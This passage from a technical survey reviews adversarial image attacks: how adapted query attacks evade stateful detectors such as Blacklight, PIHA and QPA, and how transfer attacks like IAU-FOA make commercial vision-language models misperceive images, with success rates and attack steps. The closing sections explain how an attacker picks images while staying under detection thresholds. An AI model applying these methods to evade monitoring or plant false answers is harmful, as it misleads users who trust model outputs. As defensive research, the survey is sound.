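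The attacker does not know the threshold, but every rejection or ban indicates that a query was too similar to an earlier one. The attacks by Feng and colleagues first use these responses to estimate how different queries must be, then keep them about that far apart while working towards an adversarial image.

They adapted six attacks in this way and tested them on 100 images per dataset. The standard versions all had a 0% success rate against Blacklight. The table shows results for five of the adapted versions, with query counts averaged over the successful attacks.

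| Adapted attack | Goal | Success, CIFAR-10 | Queries, CIFAR-10 | Success, ImageNet | Queries, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, with scores | Chosen label | 99% | 1,540 | 100% | 10,551 |
| Square Attack | Any wrong label | 93% | 218 | 84% | 173 |
| HopSkipJump | Chosen label | 82% | 1,615 | 50% | 27,620 |
| SurFree | Any wrong label | 81% | 145 | 93% | 1,006 |
| Boundary Attack | Any wrong label | 98% | 3,302 | 38% | 4,262 |

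Blacklight still increased the number of queries attacks needed. Ilyas and colleagues' attack needs about 900 queries on an undefended CIFAR-10 model and 1,540 on one defended by Blacklight. At commercial prices, however, the extra queries usually cost less than a dollar, and about $18 in the most expensive case.

The adapted attacks also defeated PIHA, a similar detector that blurs the image before hashing it. On each of three image sets, at least one attack succeeded against PIHA 99% or 100% of the time. Running Blacklight and PIHA together on CIFAR-10 still let 63% to 95% of attacks through.

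Simple changes to the queries had already let some very fast attacks evade detection. When Feng and colleagues slightly rotated, shifted and zoomed each query, Square Attack got past Blacklight on 33% of CIFAR-10 images after an average of two queries, which left the detector little to compare.

A defender might hide which queries have been flagged, for example by returning a random label instead of a rejection. Feng and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to recognise random answers by their distribution. Random labels could also cause the kind of error the attacker wants, because someone who sent the same picture twice might receive a wrong label for an unaltered image.

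### Catching attackers and flagging honest users

Blacklight could lower the degree of similarity at which it flags queries as suspicious. When Feng and colleagues tried this, the false-alarm rate on about a million small images rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, but every adapted attack succeeded more than 63% of the time.

Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, studied this trade-off mathematically. In their simplest model, the detector rounds each of an image's d values to the nearest whole number and raises an alarm only if two queries round to exactly the same image. Each honest image lies close to its own whole-number point. The attacker adds random noise to every value, with a standard deviation of β rounding steps. With a mistake in the last step of the proof corrected, the share of attack queries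 that the detector catches is at most

q + f · (1 − q), where q = (2Φ(0.5/β) − 1)ᵈ

Here f is the false-alarm rate, Φ is the bell-curve probability used earlier, and q is the chance that the noise leaves every rounded value unchanged when the image starts exactly on its whole-number point.

For a 32 × 32 colour image and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the limit falls abruptly as the noise grows:

| Noise, in rounding steps | Most attack queries the detector can catch |
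|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.8% |
| 0.125 | 82% |
| 0.15 | 7% |
| 0.2 | 0.1% |

In the last row, the limit equals the false-alarm rate, so the detector would be no more likely to flag an attacker's query than an honest user's. Blacklight degrades more gradually because it requires only half of its hashes to match.

Hooda and colleagues also proved a limit of the same form on the share of attacks that a detector can catch if its descriptions change smoothly with the image. The limit rises as the detector accepts more false alarms and falls as the queries get noisier. But it stays close to 100% until the noise is about as large as the average difference between two unrelated honest images. No attacker who wants an inconspicuous change would add that much noise, so the theorem does not explain why real detectors fail.

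Their experiments, which are more informative, measured false alarms for Blacklight and PIHA on samples of up to a million images. With either detector, catching more attack queries always meant flagging more benign images, and noisier queries made this trade-off worse. On ImageNet, both detectors did badly once the standard deviation of the noise exceeded about 2.6/255. This corresponds to an average change of about 2/255, which by the estimate above leaves only six hashes out of 50 in common.

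Spreading queries out also makes the attack less efficient, because a gradient estimated from distant points is less accurate. In the same experiments, following such a gradient raised the model's loss by less. This is consistent with the extra queries that Feng and colleagues' attacks needed.

### Honest pictures that look alike

Those false-alarm rates come from collections of mostly unrelated pictures. Real users also send several shots of the same scene, upload a photograph again after a lost connection, or connect a camera that hardly moves. Blacklight flags any exact repeat, because identical images have identical fingerprints. Users share one store of fingerprints, so if two people uploaded the same popular picture on the same day, Blacklight would reject the second upload. A provider could return the earlier answer instead, which would tell an attacker nothing new, but this would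 rarely help with video because its frames are rarely exact copies.

*Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured false alarms on videos of people's faces, treating every frame as a query. Blacklight flagged 31.68% of the frames and PIHA flagged 23.66%. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* used 100 sequences of 50 stills each from surveillance cameras. Blacklight flagged all 100 sequences with its CIFAR-10 settings and 96 with its ImageNet settings.

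Less sensitive settings removed these false alarms but missed many attacks. After the researchers tuned Blacklight for overall accuracy, it flagged no camera sequences, but it caught only 53 of 100 attack sequences on CIFAR-10 and 41 on ImageNet.

Banning accounts makes false alarms worse. Chen, Carlini and Wagner's detector could take less than two seconds to ban a camera that sends 30 frames a second, if successive frames were similar enough.

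### Examining a whole group of queries

Feng and colleagues' attacks keep each query just far enough from its nearest neighbour, but hundreds of their queries still resemble each other more than unrelated photographs do. Query Provenance Analysis (QPA) looks for groups of similar queries. It links each new query to the most similar earlier one, provided the two are similar enough, and uses their similarity as the link's weight. An attack's queries gradually form a large connected group, while most honest queries remain alone or in small groups.

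A group's score is the sum of its link weights. Suppose an attacker sends 200 queries, each after the first with a similarity of 0.3 to an earlier one, and an honest user sends two nearly identical photographs with a similarity of 0.9. A detector that flags any similarity above 0.5 would flag the honest user and miss the attack. Under QPA, the attack scores 199 × 0.3, or about 60, and the honest pair scores 0.9.

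QPA uses a statistical test to pick out groups with unusually high scores. A small neural network then analyses the pattern of links in the queries. This pattern can reveal an attack, which tends to send a cluster of queries around one image, move a short distance and send another cluster. QPA keeps only the 20 highest-scoring groups in memory and moves the rest to disk, which makes it faster than Blacklight and PIHA.

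The table gives averages over six attacks and up to four image sets, except for the second row, which comes from the face videos.

| | Blacklight | PIHA | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of Feng and colleagues' adapted attacks | 77.63% | 87.72% | 4.08% |
| Video frames wrongly flagged | 31.68% | 23.66% | 0.23% |
| Queries before detecting a standard attack | 5 | 5 | 20 |

QPA is slower to react because it examines only groups of more than 15 queries. On CIFAR-10, this let adapted Square Attacks succeed 20% of the time, since some images needed fewer than ten queries. QPA stopped every Square Attack on ImageNet, but Li, Zhang and colleagues used an L2 version that needed an average of 346 queries against an undefended model. The L∞ version described in the previous section needed a median of 11 on a similar network, so about half of those attacks would finish before QPA examined their queries.

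There are two other reasons to expect worse results in practice. The neural network was trained on the same attack methods used in the tests, so a new method might leave a pattern it doesn't recognise. Feng and colleagues also designed their attacks to get past detectors that compare a query with its nearest neighbour. An attacker who knew about QPA would try to keep the groups small or break the links between them. Li, Zhang and colleagues argue that attackers who pause until the store resets would still fail, but an attack designed to evade the grouping would be a harder test.

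### Following the model's answers over time

The 2026 detector in *Enhancing Stateful Detection* uses similarity only as a first filter. It collects sequences of at least 15 similar queries, then checks how the model's probabilities change from one query to the next. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the probability of the original label tends to drift in one direction. Frames from a fixed camera should produce small changes without this drift. The provider can run this check even if users see only labels.

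The check is the Ljung–Box test, a standard test for patterns over time. For a sequence of n probabilities it computes

Q = n(n + 2) · Σ rₖ² / (n − k)

where rₖ is the correlation between probabilities k queries apart, and the sum covers several values of k. A large Q means that earlier answers help to predict later ones. The detector raises an alarm if a sequence with no real pattern would produce such a large value less than 2.5% of the time.

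For each of two models, the researchers tested the detector on 100 attack sequences and 300 benign ones. Each benign sequence consisted of unrelated images, noisy copies of one image, or surveillance stills.

| Sequences flagged, out of 100 | Blacklight, CIFAR-10 | New detector, CIFAR-10 | Blacklight, ImageNet | New detector, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Unrelated images | 0 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
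| Noisy copies of one image | 97 | 0 | 76 | 0 |
| Surveillance stills | 100 | 0 | 96 | 0 |

The test flagged none of the honest sequences, but it would probably flag some if it were run on more of them. By design, it wrongly flags about 2.5% of similar sequences that have no pattern. Some honest video has a pattern, for example when a lorry slowly approaches a camera or the light fades at dusk, and the model's confidence could then drift much as it does during an attack.

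The first filter can also be stricter, because the second check can clear many of the extra false alarms. The filter uses wider bins than Blacklight and adds secret randomness to the rounding, which should make it harder for an attacker to learn how far apart queries must be to avoid detection.

Adapted versions of HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack never evaded the first filter within 50,000 queries, but this test used only 20 images from each dataset. On CIFAR-10 the same attacks also failed every time against Blacklight, although Feng and colleagues had reported success rates of 82% and 98% against it. The attacks in the 2026 test were therefore probably weaker, so their failure on CIFAR-10 is poor evidence for the new detector. The ImageNet result is more convincing because the two attacks succeeded on 35% and 55% of images against Blacklight and on none against the first filter. The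 test did not include adapted versions of Square Attack or SurFree, which need far fewer queries. The new detector took up to 20 queries on average to identify an attack on CIFAR-10 and up to 45 on ImageNet.

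## Attacks built without querying the target

An attacker who builds an adversarial image using other models needs to send it to the target only once, or not at all if someone else uploads it, so neither a query cap nor stateful detection stops the attack. The computation runs on the attacker's own computer and took between ten seconds and about six minutes per image in two 2026 studies.

In tests from August 2026, one transfer attack made five commercial vision-language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe an image as if it were a different picture chosen by the attacker 66.7% of the time. The attack used a perturbation budget of 16/255, twice the usual size.

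### Why a perturbation works on a model the attacker has never seen

Models trained on similar photographs tend to learn similar features, so a change that misleads one often misleads another. The models need not have much in common, as the linear classifiers from earlier in the report show. Suppose each model's weights have a part that all models share and a part of their own, so that the weights of any two models have a correlation ρ. On average, an attack built on one surrogate then moves the target's score by ρ times as much as a white-box attack would. Averaging the weights of k surrogates cancels some of their differences and raises that fraction from ρ to

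ρ / √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

The table gives the average shift for a correlation of only 0.1 and a budget of 8/255. The score's typical size is 0.5.

| Attack built on | 32 × 32 image | 224 × 224 image |
|---|---|---|
| One surrogate | 0.14 | 0.97 |
| Three surrogates | 0.22 | 1.5 |
| Five surrogates | 0.26 | 1.8 |
| The target itself | 1.4 | 9.7 |

At 224 × 224, even a tenth of the white-box shift is about twice the typical score. If the correlation is the same at both sizes, higher resolution helps a transfer attacker as much as it helps a white-box attacker.

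Real networks have more complicated boundaries, and an attack can fit its surrogate too closely. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and tested them under the same conditions. The table shows how often some of these attacks caused any wrong label on 1,000 photographs, using a ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16/255.

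| Attack | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% |
| Ten steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% |
| Momentum, corrected with gradients at nearby points | 99.6% | 70.8% | 31.9% |

Taking ten steps instead of one doubled success on the surrogate and reduced it on the other networks. Momentum corrects some of this by following a running total of the gradients:

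gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁

Here μ sets how much of the old total to keep. Directions that recur from step to step build up, and those that keep reversing cancel out. The vision transformer, whose design differs most from the surrogate's, was still much harder to fool than VGG-16.

### Matching the features of another picture

Because a vision-language model has no fixed list of labels, the attacker picks a target picture and alters the source photograph until public image encoders give the two similar features. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of features point in the same direction. If the source has features (3, 1) and the target has (1, 3), the similarity is 0.6. A perturbation that moves the source's features to (2, 3) raises it to 0.96.

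Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, used this approach in an attack called IAU-FOA. Its five surrogates are three versions of CLIP, an encoder called DINOv2 that learned from images without text, and a small open vision-language model. Each round has four steps:

1. Make five copies of the altered image, from a quarter to four times its brightness, and randomly strengthen or weaken each colour.
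2. For each surrogate, compare the features of the whole copy with those of the target picture.
3. Sort the features of small patches into ten groups for each picture, and match the groups of one picture with those of the other.
4. Average the gradients over all the copies and surrogates, giving more weight to surrogates whose similarity score has just risen most, and change each pixel value by 1/255.

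The attack runs for 300 rounds and keeps the total change to each value within 16/255.

Step 3 uses optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest overall matching between two sets. Suppose the source shows a butterfly on flowers and the target shows a train among rocks. In this invented example, the patch features have these similarities:

| | Train | Rocks |
|---|---|---|
| Butterfly | 0.6 | 0.2 |
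| Flowers | 0.5 | 0.4 |

If each source group took its closest match, both would match the train and the attack would leave out the rocks. Optimal transport instead chooses the complete matching with the highest total similarity. Pairing the butterfly with the train and the flowers with the rocks gives a total of 1.0, against 0.7 for the reverse. Jia and colleagues also loosen the matching for groups that resemble nothing in the target, since a forced match may rely on a quirk of one surrogate model.

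In tests on 100 pairs of pictures and six commercial models, the full attack succeeded 85.5% of the time. It succeeded 69.2% of the time without patch matching and 67.5% without the brightness and colour changes. Running it for 400 or 500 rounds gave slightly worse results than running it for 300.

Using several surrogates matters even more. Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, built a similar attack, FRA-Attack, using three versions of CLIP as surrogates. It removes the finest patterns from the gradient, on the theory that they are specific to the surrogate. It succeeded 44.5% of the time on GPT-5.4, 76.8% on Claude Opus 4.6 and 50.8% on Gemini 3 Flash. With one version of CLIP, the success rates fell to 6%, 23% and 14%.

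### Success on commercial models

Jia and colleagues took 1,000 source photographs from a 2017 attack competition and 1,000 target pictures from COCO. They asked each commercial model to describe the altered photograph and its target picture in at most 25 words. GPT-4o then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a rating of at least 0.5 counted as a success. A weak older attack scored only 0.1% on this test, so unrelated descriptions rarely pass it by accident.

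The table gives the results from August 2026 for IAU-FOA and the two strongest earlier attacks, which used the same surrogates, budget and number of rounds.

| Target model | M-Attack-v2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5% | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6% | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |
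| Average | 41.7% | 45.2% | 66.7% |

Newer versions of commercial models have not been consistently harder to fool. IAU-FOA succeeded on 69.6% of images against GPT-5.5 and somewhat less often against the three GPT-5.6 models. Its success rate fell from 82.2% on Claude Opus 4.8 to 75.6% on Opus 5, but rose from 77.6% on Gemini 3.5 Flash to 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash.

Letting a model reason before it answers makes little difference either. Yuan and colleagues' attack succeeded 46.1% of the time on GPT-5.4 with reasoning and 44.5% without it. On Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 74.0% and 76.8%. They suggest that the attack corrupts what the model perceives, so the reasoning has no accurate information with which to correct the error.

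An attacker who only wants a wrong description can succeed with smaller changes. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used a caption of the photograph to find the regions that matter most to its meaning, then concentrated the perturbation there. With an average budget of 8/255 per pixel, three CLIP surrogates and random changes to the input during the attack, GPT-5.4 gave a description that no longer fitted the photograph in 81.7% of cases, GPT-4o in 80.0% and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 66.8%. With one surrogate and no random changes, the rates were only 16.6% for GPT-4o and 12.4% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

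### How much depends on the scoring

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) reports some of the highest success rates, but it counts any similarity of at least 0.3 as a success. Its attack, VISTA, covers parts of the photograph with grey squares and asks a model about each covered version. It then puts more of the perturbation in the areas where covering changed the answers most. The VISTA-Proxy version uses an open model for these questions and never queries the target, while VISTA-Victim uses the target itself.

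Without querying the target, VISTA succeeded on 93% of 100 images against GPT-5, 81% against Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% against Claude Sonnet 4.6. The next table shows how a stricter threshold changes the results for the version that queries the target.

| Lowest similarity that counts | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97% | 85% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 59% | 31% |
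| 0.7 | 45% | 40% | 11% |

Three people judged 300 answers without seeing the automatic scores, and their majority agreed with the lower threshold of 0.3 in 93.7% of cases. The 0.5 threshold may therefore miss some answers that people would accept as matching the target. The right threshold depends on the attacker's aim, since getting a picture past a filter takes less precision than making a model name a particular person.

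Scoring doesn't explain every difference between studies. All three targeted-attack studies tested two older attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a budget of 16/255:

| Attack | Jia and colleagues, threshold 0.5 | Yuan and colleagues, threshold 0.5 | Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 42.5% | 42.1% | 9% |
| FOA-Attack | 47.4% | 49.2% | 20% |
| The study's own attack, no queries | 74.4% | 72.9% | 64% |

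The older attacks did far worse in the VISTA study, even though its scoring was more lenient. The choice of surrogates may partly explain this, but VISTA's 44-point lead over FOA-Attack on this model is probably due in large part to weak baseline results. Wang, Ge and colleagues found a similar problem with attacks on classifiers, where some published methods failed to beat established ones under equal conditions.

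### How visible the changes are

Jia and colleagues measured visibility for only three example pictures, using the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). For pixel values between 0 and 1,

PSNR = −10 · log₁₀(MSE)

so a higher value means a smaller change. The examples scored between 29.8 and 32.5, which corresponds to a typical change of 6/255 to 8/255 per value. VISTA's average of 30.2 is about the same. Changes of this size can leave a faint texture on smooth areas such as sky or skin.

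A second measure, SSIM, compares local patterns of light and dark and equals 1 for identical pictures. IAU-FOA's three examples scored from 0.73 to 0.81, while the grounding-driven attack, with its smaller budget, averaged 0.92. Both measures are calculated from the images, so they don't establish whether someone scrolling past the picture would notice anything.

Targeted attacks lose much of their power when the changes have to be fainter. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested three budgets with the version of VISTA that queries the target:

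| Budget | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 26% | 11% | 1% |
| 8/255 | 82% | 46% | 5% |
| 16/255 | 97% | 85% | 70% |

At the budget that most classifier studies use, 8/255, the attack almost always failed on Claude but still usually worked on GPT-5.

### Filters and different questions

A provider can filter every image before the model receives it. The table compares attack success rates with and without common filters. The three columns cover different models and aims, so the useful comparison is between rows within a column.

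| Filter | IAU-FOA, six commercial models | VISTA, GPT-5 | Grounding-driven attack, eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5% | 94% | 43.3% |
| JPEG compression | 80.3% | 90–96% | 29.4% |
| Fewer colour levels | 77.8% | not tested | 42.0% |
| Median filter | 60.5% | 64% | not tested |
| Averaging neighbouring pixels | not tested | 56% | not tested |
| Repair by a trained network | 58.7% (DISCO) | not tested | 25.8% (DiffPure) |

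Smoothing and repair helped most, but more than half of the targeted attacks still succeeded. None of these attacks was designed to beat a particular filter, so an adaptive attack would probably do better. Strong smoothing also removes detail that the model needs to recognise small objects and read writing.

Enlarging the altered images before sending them to GPT-5 did not reduce VISTA's success rate, which was 94% at the original 224 × 224, 96% at 512 × 512 and 94% at 768 × 768.

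Changing the wording of the prompt made little difference. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy asked for a description in four ways, and the attack's success rate varied by at most three percentage points on each model. But all four prompts asked what the picture showed, which is what the attack alters.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues tried more specific questions, most of them about text in the image. The attacker used only one surrogate and designed the attack without knowing the questions. The reported failure rate rose from 19.4% without an attack to 43.0% with one for GPT-4o, and from 17.2% to 38.0% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Specific questions may therefore protect some answers, as they did for LLaVA, but the attack still caused many errors.

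### False answers from a trusted model

People who ask a chatbot about a picture usually assume that it perceives the same picture they do. In *Laundering AI Authority*, Zhang and colleagues studied what an attacker can gain from that assumption. In one case, they altered an image of a headline about the death of a famous billionaire so that Grok would perceive a photograph of Elon Musk instead. Asked who had died that day, Grok rejected the story because it found no other reports of it. Asked simply who this was, Grok answered "Elon Musk". That was correct for the picture Grok perceived, but beside the headline it looked like confirmation that Musk was dead.

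The same method can make a model recommend the attacker's product or describe a drug that causes birth defects as safe in pregnancy. Training a model to be honest and refuse harmful requests does not prevent this, because the model misperceives the image and answers honestly based on what it perceives. Zhang and colleagues add that images designed to make a model break its rules transfer less reliably than images designed to make it misperceive something.

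Zhang, Bai and colleagues altered 100 chest X-rays and asked GPT-4.1 to choose between four diagnoses. It was wrong on 61% of them. In one case, the attack changed its answer from lung opacity, which was correct, to COVID-19, which it gave with high confidence and a detailed but false description. The researchers don't report its error rate on the unaltered X-rays, and random guessing would be wrong 75% of the time, so this single case is better evidence of what the attack can do than the overall rate.

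### What still limits these attacks

Models rely on different parts of a picture. Zhang, Bai and colleagues compared the most important fifth of the patches for LLaVA with the most important fifth for its own image encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14. The two sets shared about 20% of their patches (converted from the paper's overlap measure), no more than two random selections would. The regions that CLIP linked to the caption overlapped more with LLaVA's set, at about 36%. This may be why attacks that concentrate on the main objects named in a caption transfer better.

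The attack's success also depends on the choice of surrogate. The grounding-driven attack succeeded on LLaVA 55.4% of the time when the surrogate was LLaVA's own encoder, 36.6% with a smaller version of CLIP and 19.6% with DINOv2. An attacker cannot check which public encoder most resembles the one inside a commercial model, but can hedge by using several. Some models remain difficult to attack even with several surrogates. FRA-Attack succeeded on only 28.0% of images against Gemma 3, an open model from Google, but on 87.1% against another open model.

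A targeted attacker also has to find something false for the model to see that will lead to a useful answer. The attack on Grok failed with one question and worked with another, and attackers often can't choose what people will ask. Even complete control over what the model perceives would not make it confirm a death that its other sources contradict.

An attacker who cannot query the target cannot tell which images will fool it. This is a serious problem for someone with only one chance, but a minor one for someone who posts hundreds of pictures and needs only some of them to succeed.

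### Using a few queries to choose an image

An attacker can prepare several candidates on surrogate models, test them through the target's API or a private account, and publish one that works. If each candidate succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, at least one of k candidates succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

IAU-FOA's success rate on GPT-5.6 Luna was 55.7%. If candidates succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 80% with two candidates, 91% with three and 98% with five. The gain could be smaller because several versions of one difficult photograph may all fail together. Using different source photographs and target pictures makes the candidates more independent. Zhang and colleagues regard their success rates as lower bounds because an attacker can select images in this way.

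Testing several candidates also lets the attacker use fainter changes. By the lenient 0.3 threshold, FOA-Attack, which sends no queries, succeeded on 20% of images against GPT-5 with a budget of 4/255. With ten independent candidates, each with a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one works would rise to 89%.

Querying the target to build the image helps less. VISTA-Victim sends the target 121 queries per image, one about the original photograph and three about each of 40 covered versions. These cost $0.15 to $0.21 at commercial prices. Success was four to six percentage points higher than with the open model, but with only 100 images, some of that difference could be chance. With 61 queries to the target, VISTA did slightly worse on all three models than with none. An older attack that used about 800 queries per image to estimate gradients succeeded at most 3% of the time.

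VISTA-Victim's queries would also be easy to detect, because the attack sends each covered version three times with different questions and Blacklight flags exact repeats. Three or four finished candidates made from different photographs would look like ordinary uploads. They would be well under a cap of 100 images a day and too few for QPA, which examines only groups of more than 15 similar queries.
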